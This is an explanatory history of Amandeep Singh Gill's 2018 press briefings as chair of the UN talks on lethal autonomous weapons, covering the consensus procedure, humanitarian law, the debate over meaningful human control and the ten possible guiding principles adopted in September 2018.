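# Amandeep Singh Gill's 2018 press briefings as chair of the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

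## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the role of their chair

Amandeep Singh Gill, then India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, chaired the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2017 and 2018. The talks take place under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). LAWS are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. This definition is rough because the states at the talks had not agreed on one, and some did not want one yet. Gill briefed the press around the sessions of April and August 2018, as he had around the first formal session in November 2017.

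The briefings matter because outsiders had little official information while a session was under way. The April 2018 session had no live broadcast, according to *New Treaty Needed to Ban Killer Robots* (2018), a press release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants these weapons banned. Selected government statements went online, and the campaigners held their own briefings. For 2017, UN Geneva's page *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017) has a recording of one morning and a log of who spoke when, which is more useful to historians than it was to reporters on deadline. The chair could give the press an official view of the whole meeting, but it was his own account and no state had endorsed it.

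### The treaty and its expert group

The CCW covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its main text contains general provisions, and the restrictions are in five protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A protocol binds only the states that join it. At the end of 2016, 123 states belonged to the convention but only 91 to the protocol on explosive remnants, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

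This design lets states add a sixth protocol without reopening the other five, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons hoped they would do so. The 1995 protocol set a precedent by banning blinding lasers before any army had used them. In the magazine *UN Chronicle*, Gill gave a different reason for holding the talks under the CCW (United Nations, 2018). The convention tries to balance military necessity (what armed forces need to do to win) against humanitarian limits on how they do it, and Gill thought this balance gave states with very different views room to start talking. Gill also noted that the countries with established or emerging abilities in artificial intelligence, among them China, Israel, Russia and the United States, all belong to the convention.

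The CCW's member states took up the subject in 2013, after Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, had reported on lethal robots. They held an informal meeting of experts each year from 2014 to 2016, the first under a French chair and the other two under a German one. In December 2016 the treaty's five-yearly review conference made the talks formal by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The conference gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017, asked it for a report and named Gill as its chair.

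The group was open to every interested state, UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and registered non-governmental organisations (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018), whereas other UN groups of this kind are closed. Its mandate was to discuss the technology and recommend further work, but not to negotiate a treaty. For this reason, the campaign group Reaching Critical Will complained in *States agree to a formal process on autonomous weapons*, its bulletin on the review conference, that states had taken "the most minimal steps possible".

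### Consensus, and what a chair can do under it

The GGE works by consensus. States do not vote, and a text passes if no state party objects to it. The treaty's members restated this rule for the group at their annual meeting in November 2017, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that meeting records an example. The chairperson had proposed a revised agenda after consulting states about the use of explosive weapons in populated areas, but there was no consensus on it, so the meeting returned to the agenda from three months earlier. A lack of consensus can also block the result of a year's work or more. In 2021 the GGE could not agree on a report, and its chair at the time issued a personal summary instead, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*.

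A single state can therefore stop a treaty. It rarely has to, because a delegation known to object to a sentence can usually get it softened. States' objections can also reinforce each other. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a daily bulletin on the November 2017 session, described a catch-22 in which Israel thought it too early to define autonomous weapons, while the United Kingdom thought it too early to ban them without a definition. Together, these positions would be enough to block a treaty, even if neither state opposed one permanently.

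Gill defended consensus in the Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023), a podcast interview. He argued that giving every country a say takes time, and that quick agreements among like-minded states leave the others behind. A more practical argument for consensus on weapons is that a ban would restrain few of them if the states that build them did not join. But consensus also lets those states delay everyone else, which causes most of the frustration with the GGE.

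The chair had considerable control over the order of business. Gill organised the sessions with help from the UN's disarmament office, drew up the programme of work, circulated a paper of questions, and drafted and redrafted the report. He also put off the discussion of a working definition until 2018. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected to this in *States convene to discuss killer robots*, its guide to the November session. The campaigners also said that human rights were missing from the agenda, and thought that some of Gill's questions strayed into artificial intelligence and society at large. Gill had explained the choice in an introduction to a volume of essays from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017). He wrote that eighteen months is a long time in technology, and that diplomats needed to catch up on the facts before they could usefully discuss policy.

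A chair can also write a summary of the debate, for which the chair alone is responsible. Because states do not negotiate the summary line by line, it can present opposing views, and it commits nobody. In his United Nations essay, Gill called the summary a practical device for recording the range of opinion while the agreed conclusions stayed short.

Gill could influence the outcome only through persuasion. The GGE took no formal decisions and reported to the annual meeting of the treaty's members, which decided whether the talks would continue. Anja Kaspersen, who headed the UN disarmament office in Geneva at the time, recalled in the Carnegie Council interview that Gill, a published poet, sometimes brought poetry into arms control negotiations when they grew tense.

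### The law that already applied

All sides at the talks appealed to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Neil Davison of the ICRC set out the relevant rules in the UNODA volume. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones, and active fighters from those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rules on precautions require them, among other things, to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

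Davison argued that these duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, and that nobody can transfer them to a machine. Proportionality is a judgement about a particular place and moment, because a bridge that is empty at night may be full of people at noon. If a weapon roams a wide area for hours looking for targets, with nobody supervising it, the commander who launched it does not know exactly where or when it will strike, and it is hard to see how that commander could have judged proportionality. On this view, the weapon and the way people use it must leave them able to make the judgements the law requires. Davison did not conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some missile defence systems already select and attack targets by themselves.

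Under IHL, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must also determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and each state reviews its own weapons. In December 2016 the CCW's members recalled the duty and promised to urge reviews on states "which do not already do so", so some states were evidently not conducting them. Acheson reported that at the November 2017 session Finland, Israel, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured such reviews as the best way to deal with autonomous weapons. China replied that national reviews were useful but that states also needed to work on the problem together. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, asked how reviewers could vouch for a system that goes on learning after they have finished, a problem that a one-off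 inspection does not obviously solve.

### The first formal session, November 2017

The GGE nearly failed to meet in its first year, 2017, because several states had not paid their dues to the convention. Brazil owed most of the debt. The opening session, planned for April, was postponed to August and then cancelled. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also blamed a UN accounting system that required states to pay for a meeting in full before it took place. Brazil paid later in the year, and the group met from 13 to 17 November, for five days instead of ten.

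Mary Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 86 countries in attendance. Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so her account is partisan, though detailed. Gill's "food-for-thought" paper was three pages of broad questions about the technology, its military effects, and law and ethics. Sixteen delegations commented on it. Expert panels filled much of the rest of the week. On the first afternoon Gill tried to draw out the wider issues that new technologies raise, but both the panellists and the states kept returning to weapons.

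The most widely noticed event of the week was a film screening outside Gill's programme. On 13 November, at a side event organised by the campaigners, the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley showed *Slaughterbots*, a film from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. The fictional film runs just under eight minutes and is about tiny drones that find and kill people by themselves. Wareham credited it with much of the press coverage in the following two weeks, and it was part of the background when Gill briefed reporters.

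Gill presented a draft report on the Thursday and an amended one on the Friday, with a chair's summary. Most states thought the draft lacked ambition and urgency. Gill replied that he shared the disappointment from a national perspective, but that it could sharpen the next year's discussion. The group adopted the report at about seven that evening.

Its conclusions were brief. The CCW was the appropriate framework for the subject. IHL applied fully to all weapons systems, including the potential development and use of LAWS. States remained responsible for any new weapon they deployed in armed conflict, and the group's work should not hamper civilian research, as Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* noted. For 2018 the group set itself three subjects:

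- the "characterization" of the systems under discussion, meaning a description of them that stops short of a legal definition;
- the interaction of people and machines in developing, deploying and using such weapons;
- possible options for dealing with the humanitarian and security problems.

The conclusion that IHL applies to these weapons seems the most important, but it calls for caution because everyone could accept it despite their disagreements. Germany and Switzerland, for instance, held that IHL fully governs such weapons, while Brazil, Cuba and Pakistan held that such weapons could never comply with it. Gill later called the conclusion an important early assurance, and acknowledged that it did not settle whether the world needed new rules.

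### "The robots are not taking over the world"

Gill took journalists' questions in Geneva before the session opened (Diva International, *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to Meet*, 2017). He gave his best-known briefing at the end of the session, on Friday 17 November. "The robots are not taking over the world," he told reporters, adding that humans were still in charge and that one should be careful about "emotionalizing or dramatizing this issue". The Associated Press reported the remarks in a story that CBS News ran as *UN To Debate Future Use Of 'Killer Robots'*. According to the story, Gill also listed ideas that states had raised during the week: a legally binding instrument, a code of conduct, and a process for reviewing technology.

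According to Agence France-Presse (AFP), in *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017), reporters had put to Gill the criticism that the talks were too slow. He answered that he was very happy with the start and that it would be "unwise for us to rush" at this stage. The line about robots was therefore a defence of the pace of diplomacy and should not be read as a considered forecast. In the UNODA volume of the same month, Gill was much graver, writing that what might be different this time was "the prospect of losing human control" over the waging of war. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about the present and the second about what may come, but a newspaper reader would have seen only the first.

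The campaigners were not reassured. Wareham told AFP that countries had no time to waste on just talking while armed forces and defence companies were investing heavily in such weapons. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty by the end of 2019. The ICRC had not called for a ban, but Kathleen Lawand, head of its arms unit, also said that limits were "urgently needed". The campaign did claim some progress, saying that most nations now saw a need for a legally binding instrument. It based this on its own count of speeches, which relied partly on a statement Venezuela had made for the Non-Aligned Movement and its more than 100 members. The conclusions that states adopted contain no such agreement.

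Gill may have caused some of the delay, since he had chosen to leave definitions for later. But unpaid dues had halved the group's meeting time, and no chair could have pushed a treaty past the states that opposed one. A week later, the annual meeting gave the GGE another ten days for 2018 and kept Gill as chair. The campaign had asked for at least four weeks of meetings and called 2017 a "lost year". In late December, the convention's officeholders, including Gill, announced that they would bring the first session of 2018 forward to February. In January, after checking whether rooms and money were available, Gill announced that it would take place on 9 to 13 April after all.

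## The April 2018 briefing and the debate over human control

Gill spoke to reporters again three days before the April session opened, at the UN's regular press briefing in Geneva. The other speakers discussed the shootings in Gaza, Venezuelan refugees and the World Health Organization's seventieth birthday. UN Geneva's *Regular Press Briefing by the Information Service* is an undated summary that paraphrases the speakers, but its references to protests expected in Gaza that day and World Health Day on 7 April, among other items, suggest the briefing took place on Friday 6 April. Gill also published an article about the talks on LinkedIn on 6 April.

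Gill told reporters that the group would take up four issues: how to characterize autonomous systems; the human element, meaning the "touch points" where people and machines interact; the military uses of the technology, on which a panel of experts would speak; and options for addressing the security concerns. The group had chosen three of these subjects in November and later added the military uses. He mentioned legally binding instruments, politically binding documents and other forms of international governance as options, but did not say which he preferred. According to the UN summary, he announced two weeks of discussion, and Agence France-Presse, in *UN reopens talks on defining 'killer robots'* (2018), gave the closing date as 20 April. The session lasted five days, with five more to follow in August, so Gill was probably giving the total for the year.

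Asked about the choice of forum, Gill defended the CCW's balance of military and humanitarian concerns on practical grounds. He said armed forces would stay away unless they trusted the talks to give enough weight to military necessity. The CCW's procedures also let companies and academics take part. Gill had met industry leaders such as Google and Apple the week before and hoped to work more closely with industry associations in 2018. The meeting came at an awkward time for Google. According to Wareham, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had written to the company in March about its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used artificial intelligence to analyse drone footage. The UN's notes on the briefing do not include anything the companies told Gill.

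Gill said of the pace of the talks, "We are struggling for a good reason because these are complex issues." AFP's report presented this as an answer to people who found the process frustrating. In the UN summary, he makes the same point right after mentioning Google and Apple, and says that "all stakeholders" are struggling. AFP's report made him appear to be excusing slow diplomats, but he seems to have meant that the companies had no ready answers either.

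Gill wanted three things by the end of the year: a report adopted by consensus, groundwork for identifying autonomous systems and the points where human involvement would be useful, and a clearer view of the political options. His goals did not include a treaty. He also hoped that states would keep evaluating the technology, as they did under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Gill expected to hold a press event towards the end of the session, but no record of it has been found. The list of coming press conferences at the end of the UN summary does not include it. Wareham's account of the week mentions no briefing by Gill, though it does mention one that the UN correspondents' association in Geneva held with two campaigners on 9 April. UN Geneva's *Second 2018 meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2018) announces a briefing on the August session. Gill may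 still have spoken to reporters during the week of the April session.

### Describing the weapons

Eighty-four states took part in the April session and took no formal decisions. They spent three sittings on characterization, three on human-machine interaction and one on what to do next. On 25 April Gill published his own account, the UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). It is a good guide to the arguments, but it mostly attributes them to unnamed "delegations" or "some delegations", so readers often can't tell which states made them.

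Gill offered delegates four approaches to characterization:

- The separative approach sets aside characteristics that have nothing to do with the CCW's purposes and keeps those that clearly do.
- The cumulative approach gathers proposed characteristics in a master list, such as targeting performance, reliability or subordination to the chain of command, and tests each one against technical, legal and political criteria.
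- The accountability approach asks which functions and decisions people hand over to a machine, and in what setting, so that states and individuals can still answer for the result. It does without levels of autonomy.
- The purpose-oriented and effect-based approach starts from the consequences that states want or want to avoid.

In discussing the purpose-oriented approach, some delegations said that policy should drive definitions. The proposed definitions already implied policy choices. One described a system able to understand "higher level intent" and choose its own course of action. No army had such a system in 2018, so a state that accepted this definition could agree to strict rules without giving up any weapons it owned. A broader definition, in the UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), covered any system that can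 select and attack targets without human intervention, which would include missile defences already in service.

Many delegations doubted that a technical threshold of autonomy could settle the debate. They argued that autonomy is a spectrum and that nobody could say at what point on it a weapon becomes a problem. Laws often draw a line across a spectrum, as speed limits do, but a car has one speed at a time, while a weapon has many functions, each with its own degree of autonomy. An aircraft may take off, navigate and land by itself but fire only when a person orders it to. A fixed gun may do nothing by itself except choose targets and shoot at them. A scale of overall autonomy would probably rank the aircraft higher, although only the gun is autonomous in the critical functions. The technology also changes quickly, so a threshold written in 2018 might soon have been out of date.

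Delegations concluded that technical features were not enough on their own, but did not dismiss them as useless. Gill noted a feeling that the group could postpone several disputes, including whether the weapons had to be lethal, whether a weapon with a stop button counted, and whether any such weapons existed yet.

### The sunrise slide

With his "sunrise slide", Gill moved the question from how autonomous a machine is to where people can affect what it does. The version he showed in April had four touch points, from research to use. Some delegations wanted to add one stage before these and one after, and the report of the August session lists six, numbered 0 to 5.

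Political direction (0) comes before development. A government sets its policy on such weapons and decides whether to build or buy them, and it can stop a project at this stage.

In research and development (1), programmers write the algorithms, specialists train the software and engineers build the hardware. Their choices limit what later users can do, since an operator can interrupt a weapon only if the designers have made that possible. Delegates heard about an underwater vessel, then under development, that would compare its sonar readings with a register of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian one. The people who compile that register therefore make part of the targeting decision long before any attack.

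Testing, evaluation and certification (2) includes the legal review of new weapons. Mary Cummings of Duke University, a former US Navy fighter pilot, told the April panel of experts that she worried about how anyone would certify autonomous weapons. Gill remarked that this was why testing needed its own touch point. Delegates again raised the problem of weapons that keep learning after their review. At the August panel, Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, said that changes to existing weapons also posed a difficulty, because a state has to decide which changes are large enough to call for a review.

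The next stage covers deployment, training, and command and control (3). Delegations wanted people to set and adjust the mission and to decide when and where a weapon uses force. They also wanted a communication link, even an intermittent one, between the weapon and the chain of command. Training was added to this stage in August.

During use (4), the operator must understand the situation and be able to override or abort, either throughout the targeting cycle or at least while the weapon selects and engages its target. In the assessment after use (5), people establish what happened and who is accountable, which may require a weapon whose actions they can record, audit or explain.

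A line on the slide marked a political limit. Gill explained that national rules could cover every stage, but international or industry rules might not. States guard their laboratories and procurement plans closely, and the earliest touch points are the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Control, supervision or judgement

According to Wareham, virtually every state that spoke in April wanted people to keep control over weapons and the use of force. Loose wording made some of this agreement possible. Gill listed four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns in circulation as terms for further discussion. These combine into 192 phrases, from ensuring meaningful human control to preserving a minimum level of human supervision.

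The nouns have different meanings. Control suggests that somebody can direct the weapon or stop it. Under supervision or oversight, the weapon may act by itself while somebody watches and steps in if it goes wrong. A commander can exercise judgement hours before the weapon fires and have no contact with it afterwards. An operator with a finger on the button has control but may exercise no judgement if the screen shows only a box marked as a target.

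Delegations pointed out that IHL contains no express duty of human control, though one could derive it from the duty to comply with the law. If that derivation is sound, a treaty on human control would spell out an existing obligation; otherwise, only a new rule could make control binding. The wording of a rule also affects what it would forbid. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2* records that someone observed on the opening day that calling for meaningful human control and calling for a prohibition were two sides of the same coin. A rule requiring meaningful human control over every weapon would ban weapons without it, so a government that wants to avoid a ban has a reason to prefer a weaker adjective than "meaningful".

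The titles of the working papers reflected these preferences. The United Kingdom took up Gill's touch points and wrote of "human control over weapon development and targeting cycles". France and the United States used the same title for their August papers, about "human-machine interaction", which they took from the agenda. In April, the ICRC had included human control in the title of a paper on ethics, and the United States had submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of the technology.

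Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy told the August panel that weapons must carry out human intentions, and that commanders are responsible for the use of force whatever weapon they use. A commander could meet that standard by exercising judgment beforehand, without steering or watching the weapon afterwards. Korpela added that if autonomy brought humanitarian benefits and better compliance with the law, it would be more ethical to use it than not.

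Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian robotics professor, had made the same point in April. He told delegates that human error caused ten per cent of all losses of unmanned systems, and asked whether it was better to let an operator make a fatal mistake or to use a smart weapon that killed fewer people. Cummings also thought that autonomous weapons could be far more discriminating than people, whose reactions are slow, but only once engineers had solved the problems of computer perception. Gautam Shroff of Tata Consultancy Services cautioned in August that deep learning systems that are usually accurate still make glaring errors with great confidence. An average error rate does not show whether the remaining errors are ones that anyone would have caught.

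### What is left at the moment of attack

On 11 April two campaign groups pressed states to explain what they meant. Maya Brehm spoke for one of them, Article 36. Several delegations had promised that people would take the "ultimate" decision on the use of force. In Article 36's *Drawing a line* (2018), Brehm asked whether someone takes that decision by switching on a weapon without knowing where, when or what it may strike, or whether the person must know the particular target and its location at the time. She also noted that saying humans should be *able* to make ultimate decisions is very different from saying that they *must*.

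Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, spoke for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of researchers. In its statement, ICRAC (2018), he separated control by design from control by use. Control by design means building a weapon so that it cannot operate without meaningful human control. Control by use concerns what the operator must do in the targeting cycle, and Sharkey set three conditions for it, ideally to be met in every attack:

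- a commander or operator is fully aware of the target area and can react to changes since the planning of the attack;
- someone actively thinks about the target, with enough time to consider whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate and what harm might follow;
- someone can quickly suspend or abort the attack.

Neither speaker rejected the idea of control at several stages, and Brehm welcomed it. But their demands raise a serious objection to how states might use the slide. Brehm held, much as Davison of the ICRC had, that the law requires people to assess each attack in the circumstances of the time. If so, extra care during development cannot make up for a lack of control during an attack. A state could point to sound policy, good engineering, thorough tests and a trained commander, and still have nobody who knows what the weapon is about to hit. Before the August session, Sharkey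 told the technology site Verdict that states were beginning to come forward and that most of them wanted to ensure human control was "somewhere there", a standard that control at any stage would meet.

Delegates examined an anti-tank artillery system that leaves soldiers little control. Its warhead releases two munitions over an area the soldiers choose. Each munition scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. The soldiers cannot guide the munitions or call them off after release, so the system fails Sharkey's third condition. It had been in service for fifteen years, and two states had approved it in legal reviews. Its presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive warhead, so it may do less harm than the weapon it replaces.

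According to the UN Group of Governmental Experts, some delegations answered the objection by saying that no single touch point can describe the whole human role and that a "human in the loop" is no "silver bullet". They argued that spreading control over several stages does not dilute responsibility, because accountability runs through all of them. This view has some merit, because if the designers give an operator bad information and two seconds to decide, the operator is in the loop but controls very little.

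But accountability, which determines who answers for a strike afterwards, is different from control. A court could hold a commander responsible for a strike that the commander could not have foreseen or stopped. The reply shows that the early stages are necessary, but not that they are enough. Anthony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, put the open question to the August panel: at what point in the chain of decisions leading to the use of force is it acceptable for human involvement to end?

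### A worked example: C-RAM

Shortly before the August session, Gill gave an interview to the technology news site The Verge, published as *Inside the United Nations' effort to regulate autonomous killer robots*. Asked what a "killer robot" might be, he gave the example of C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar), a system that the United States had deployed in Iraq. He said that it responds autonomously to incoming fire with a degree of human control, and that the talks had discussed "how meaningful that control is". He was very likely thinking of the April session, where delegates studied a defensive weapon of this kind, though his summary does not name it.

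The table illustrates the six touch points using such a system. Its division of labour is plausible but does not come from American procedures or from Gill.

| Touch point | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Political direction | Ministers and defence officials | Whether bases under rocket fire need an automatic defence, and that it may fire only at projectiles |
| 1. Research and development | Engineers and programmers | Which radar tracks count as incoming fire, and how an operator can halt the gun |
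| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Testers and military lawyers | Whether the system reliably tells a mortar shell from a friendly helicopter, and where its use would be lawful |
| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | The base commander | Where the gun stands, in which directions it may fire, and when to switch it to automatic |
| 4. Use and abort | The operator | Whether to stop the gun in the few seconds after the software has picked out a shell and aimed |
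| 5. Post-use assessment | Commanders and investigators | Whether the firing was justified, where the debris fell, and what to change |

The software performs both critical functions here, and the person at stage 4 has little more than a veto. This satisfies Sharkey's demand for a quick way to abort but hardly his demand for time to deliberate. Most of the human judgement happens at stage 3, when the commander decides where and when the gun may fire.

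That may be good enough for C-RAM, because the gun defends a fixed place and its target is a shell in flight. People can settle nearly everything that matters about such a target beforehand, except the risk to aircraft and to anyone living under the line of fire. If an army installed similar software on a vehicle and sent it into a town to look for enemy fighters, the same officials, engineers, lawyers and commanders could fill the same rows of the table. But none of them could know in advance whether a man in a doorway would be fighting, surrendering or fetching his children. The slide shows where people can exercise control, but not how much they need at each point, which depends on the target and the surroundings.

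Gill thought that images of Terminators and drones going berserk did not help the discussion. He told The Verge that the best way to frame the problem was "the loss of human control", which he described as autonomy that makes human supervision hard in practice. This framing also covered driverless cars and hackers who poison training data. He worried about friendly fire on the battlefield and about weapons accidentally setting off hostilities between states.

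This framing is useful because nobody has to decide first how autonomous a machine is. But it favored some of the approaches Gill had put to delegates in April over others, since the accountability approach deliberately avoided categories based on the loss of control. The word "loss" also suggests a breakdown, as do most of Gill's examples, but a weapon can kill the wrong person while working exactly as its designers intended, under a commander who never had the means to supervise it.

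## The August 2018 briefing and the ten possible guiding principles

The year's second session opened in Geneva on 27 August, and Gill briefed reporters that day. He told them that some states wanted a legal ban, some a political agreement without legal force, and some no change at all. Keaten's (2018) Associated Press story, *Experts assemble for UN-hosted meeting on 'killer robots'*, quoted Gill as saying that states were "coming closer to an agreement on what should be the guiding principles". The principles would guide how states behaved and how they developed and deployed such weapons. "And this is not an insignificant outcome," he added.

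The caption in UN Photo's *Chair of Governmental Group of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the archive entry for a picture of the press conference, places the event after the session. But the archive dates the picture to 27 August at 1.25 p.m., which fits the Associated Press story. The caption also assigns the expert group to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate body, so it was probably just written carelessly.

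Gill expressed satisfaction with the outcome after it was reached. Voice of America's *Group* (2018), a news report from the following week, says he warned against attributing human qualities to these weapons and insisted that they were not like "Iron Man and Terminator". The report gives no date or occasion for the remark, which could equally have come from an interview, a written statement or a second press conference.

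### Three camps and four options

Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted the group to negotiate a treaty "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". This was broader than the ban Gill had described to reporters, since a treaty could also oblige states to keep people in control without listing forbidden weapons. When the session opened, 26 states wanted a ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Negotiate a Ban Treaty to Retain Human Control Over Force* (2018). By November there were 28, according to Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. Three of these, Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe, had not joined the convention, so they could not help form a consensus. In *New law needed now*, Acheson (2018) wrote that the "vast majority" of countries wanted to negotiate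 a treaty. This claim relied heavily on statements the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group made on behalf of their members.

China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council to call for a ban, but the ban it proposed in April was narrow. It covered the use of the weapons and left states free to develop and produce them. According to Boulanin and colleagues, it applied to weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once activated, unable to discriminate between the conditions of an attack, and able to evolve. This definition would exclude any weapon with an off switch. It would also exclude almost any weapon an army would want to buy, because commanders have little use for one that they cannot stop and that attacks indiscriminately. IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China did not support a ban in the position paper that set out the definition,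 as an article in Lawfare noted, but Chinese diplomats called for one a few days later. China could therefore join the ban's supporters with little effect on its own weapons programmes.

France and Germany had proposed a political declaration in 2017. Governments would affirm that people should make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct and regular reviews of the technology could follow. They hoped that supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept this, and some delegations saw it as a step towards a treaty. Acheson objected that a declaration under the CCW would need the same consensus as a treaty, so the United States and Russia could block either. The objection proved correct that week, although like-minded governments could still have signed a declaration outside the CCW.

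The United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed all new measures. On 29 August Joshua Dorosin, a State Department lawyer, said negotiating a treaty, a declaration or a code of conduct was "premature", as Klare (2018) reported in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'*. Boulanin and colleagues wrote that the United States and Russia did not want to start before the group had a working definition, yet according to Keaten, the United States had also argued that it was too early to define the weapons. It is hard to see when negotiations could have begun on those terms. Klare attributed American resistance to the Trump administration's hostility to international constraints and its belief that the country needed to lead in artificial intelligence and robotics to compete with China and Russia. The five states themselves said they wanted to explore the weapons' potential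 benefits.

Not every state belonged clearly to one camp. On 30 August Acheson still counted Australia among the supporters of a declaration, and Wareham told Voice of America that Australia's place among the opponents was unexpected. The United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient and refused a mandate to negotiate, according to *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, an article by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. But the UK was open to discussing a declaration, and other delegations treated its paper on human control as a starting point.

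In the group's report, the three camps became four options: a treaty, a declaration, better application of existing law, and no further legal measures. The extra option came mainly from splitting the camp Gill had described as wanting no change. Some opponents of new rules still wanted states to compare their weapons reviews and share good practice, while others thought nothing more was needed because IHL already applied in full. Delegates felt that the four options were "not necessarily mutually exclusive". For example, a government might improve its weapons reviews now, sign a declaration next year and still want a treaty. The fourth option is the exception, because a state that sees no need for further legal measures has no reason to negotiate them.

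### Adoption in the early hours

Gill circulated his draft conclusions on the Wednesday evening. Even at that stage, their strongest recommendation was ten more days of talks in 2019. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists further drafts from Thursday and Friday, and the final text from Saturday 1 September.

Acheson (2018) reported in *Effectuating our intention* that some delegations proposed so many changes on Thursday that they "essentially rewrote the document". Gill had added to the difficulty by introducing the terms "human agency", although delegates had been discussing human control, and "technology lighthouse mechanism", which no delegation understood.

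On Friday, delegates realized that they had to agree on a set of principles. According to *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018), many had not expected this, and governments can later cite such texts to limit discussion. Delegates disagreed most sharply about ethics and human rights. In the chamber of the UN Human Rights Council, where the talks had moved on Tuesday, the United States and Russia argued that human rights law did not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons. Austria and Costa Rica insisted on mentioning both ethics and human rights. The final text includes "relevant ethical perspectives" but does not name human rights law. The omission matters outside armed conflict, where IHL does not apply and human rights law governs the use of force by police and border guards.

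The other dispute was about the possible benefits of autonomous weapons. Australia asked Gill to say more about them, while Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept principles that mentioned any. The ten principles do not use the word "benefits", though one of them keeps part of the idea.

Delegates missed dinner, shared snacks and adopted the report at about 1.15 on Saturday morning. *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* (Surber, 2018), an observer's account for the ICT4Peace Foundation, says this was about eight hours late. The agreed text was much shorter than Gill's original draft.

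### The ten principles

The table paraphrases the principles in the order they appear in the report by the UN Group of Governmental Experts. Most of them do not specify who should act, so some entries in the third column are inferences.

| Principle | What it asks | Of whom | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Existing law | IHL continues to apply in full to all weapons, including any LAWS that states may develop or use | Everyone whom IHL already binds | A statement of law, without "must" or "should" |
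| (b) Human responsibility | People keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine; this covers the weapon's whole life | Nobody named; in practice states and their forces | "Must" for keeping responsibility, "should be considered" for the whole life |
| (c) Accountability | Someone answers under international law for developing, deploying and using any new weapon, including by operating it within a responsible human chain of command and control | Nobody named; in practice states and their forces | "Must" |
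| (d) Weapons reviews | Before adopting a new weapon or method of warfare, a state determines whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances | States, in line with their existing obligations | "Must" |
| (e) Security | Consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists getting the weapon | Those who develop or acquire the weapons | "Should be considered" |
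| (f) Risk | Assess and reduce risks during design, development, testing and deployment | Nobody named; in practice developers and armed forces | "Should" |
| (g) Compliance | Consider the use of the technology in upholding IHL and other legal obligations | Nobody named | "Consideration should be given" |
| (h) No human traits | Do not treat the technology as if it were a person | Those who draft policy | "Should not" |
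| (i) Peaceful uses | Do not hamper progress in civilian autonomous technology or access to it | CCW members, in their talks and any measures they adopt | "Should not" |
| (j) Forum | Nothing; states describe the CCW as an appropriate framework that balances military necessity and humanitarian considerations | CCW members | A statement |

The word "must" appears only in principles (b), (c) and (d), which largely restate duties that states had already accepted. The duty to review weapons in (d) depends on "States' obligations under international law", and in his summary Gill mentions a legal requirement only for states that have joined the 1977 protocol. A state outside that protocol could agree to (d) without changing its practice. None of the ten principles forbids a weapon or limits how anyone may use one.

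The paragraph introducing the list weakens it further. States affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and in this paragraph proposed them only as a guide to "the continued work of the Group". On the Monday, Gill had told reporters that the principles would guide the behaviour of states and the deployment of weapons around the world. By Saturday, states had agreed to something much more limited, and the title described the principles as "possible".

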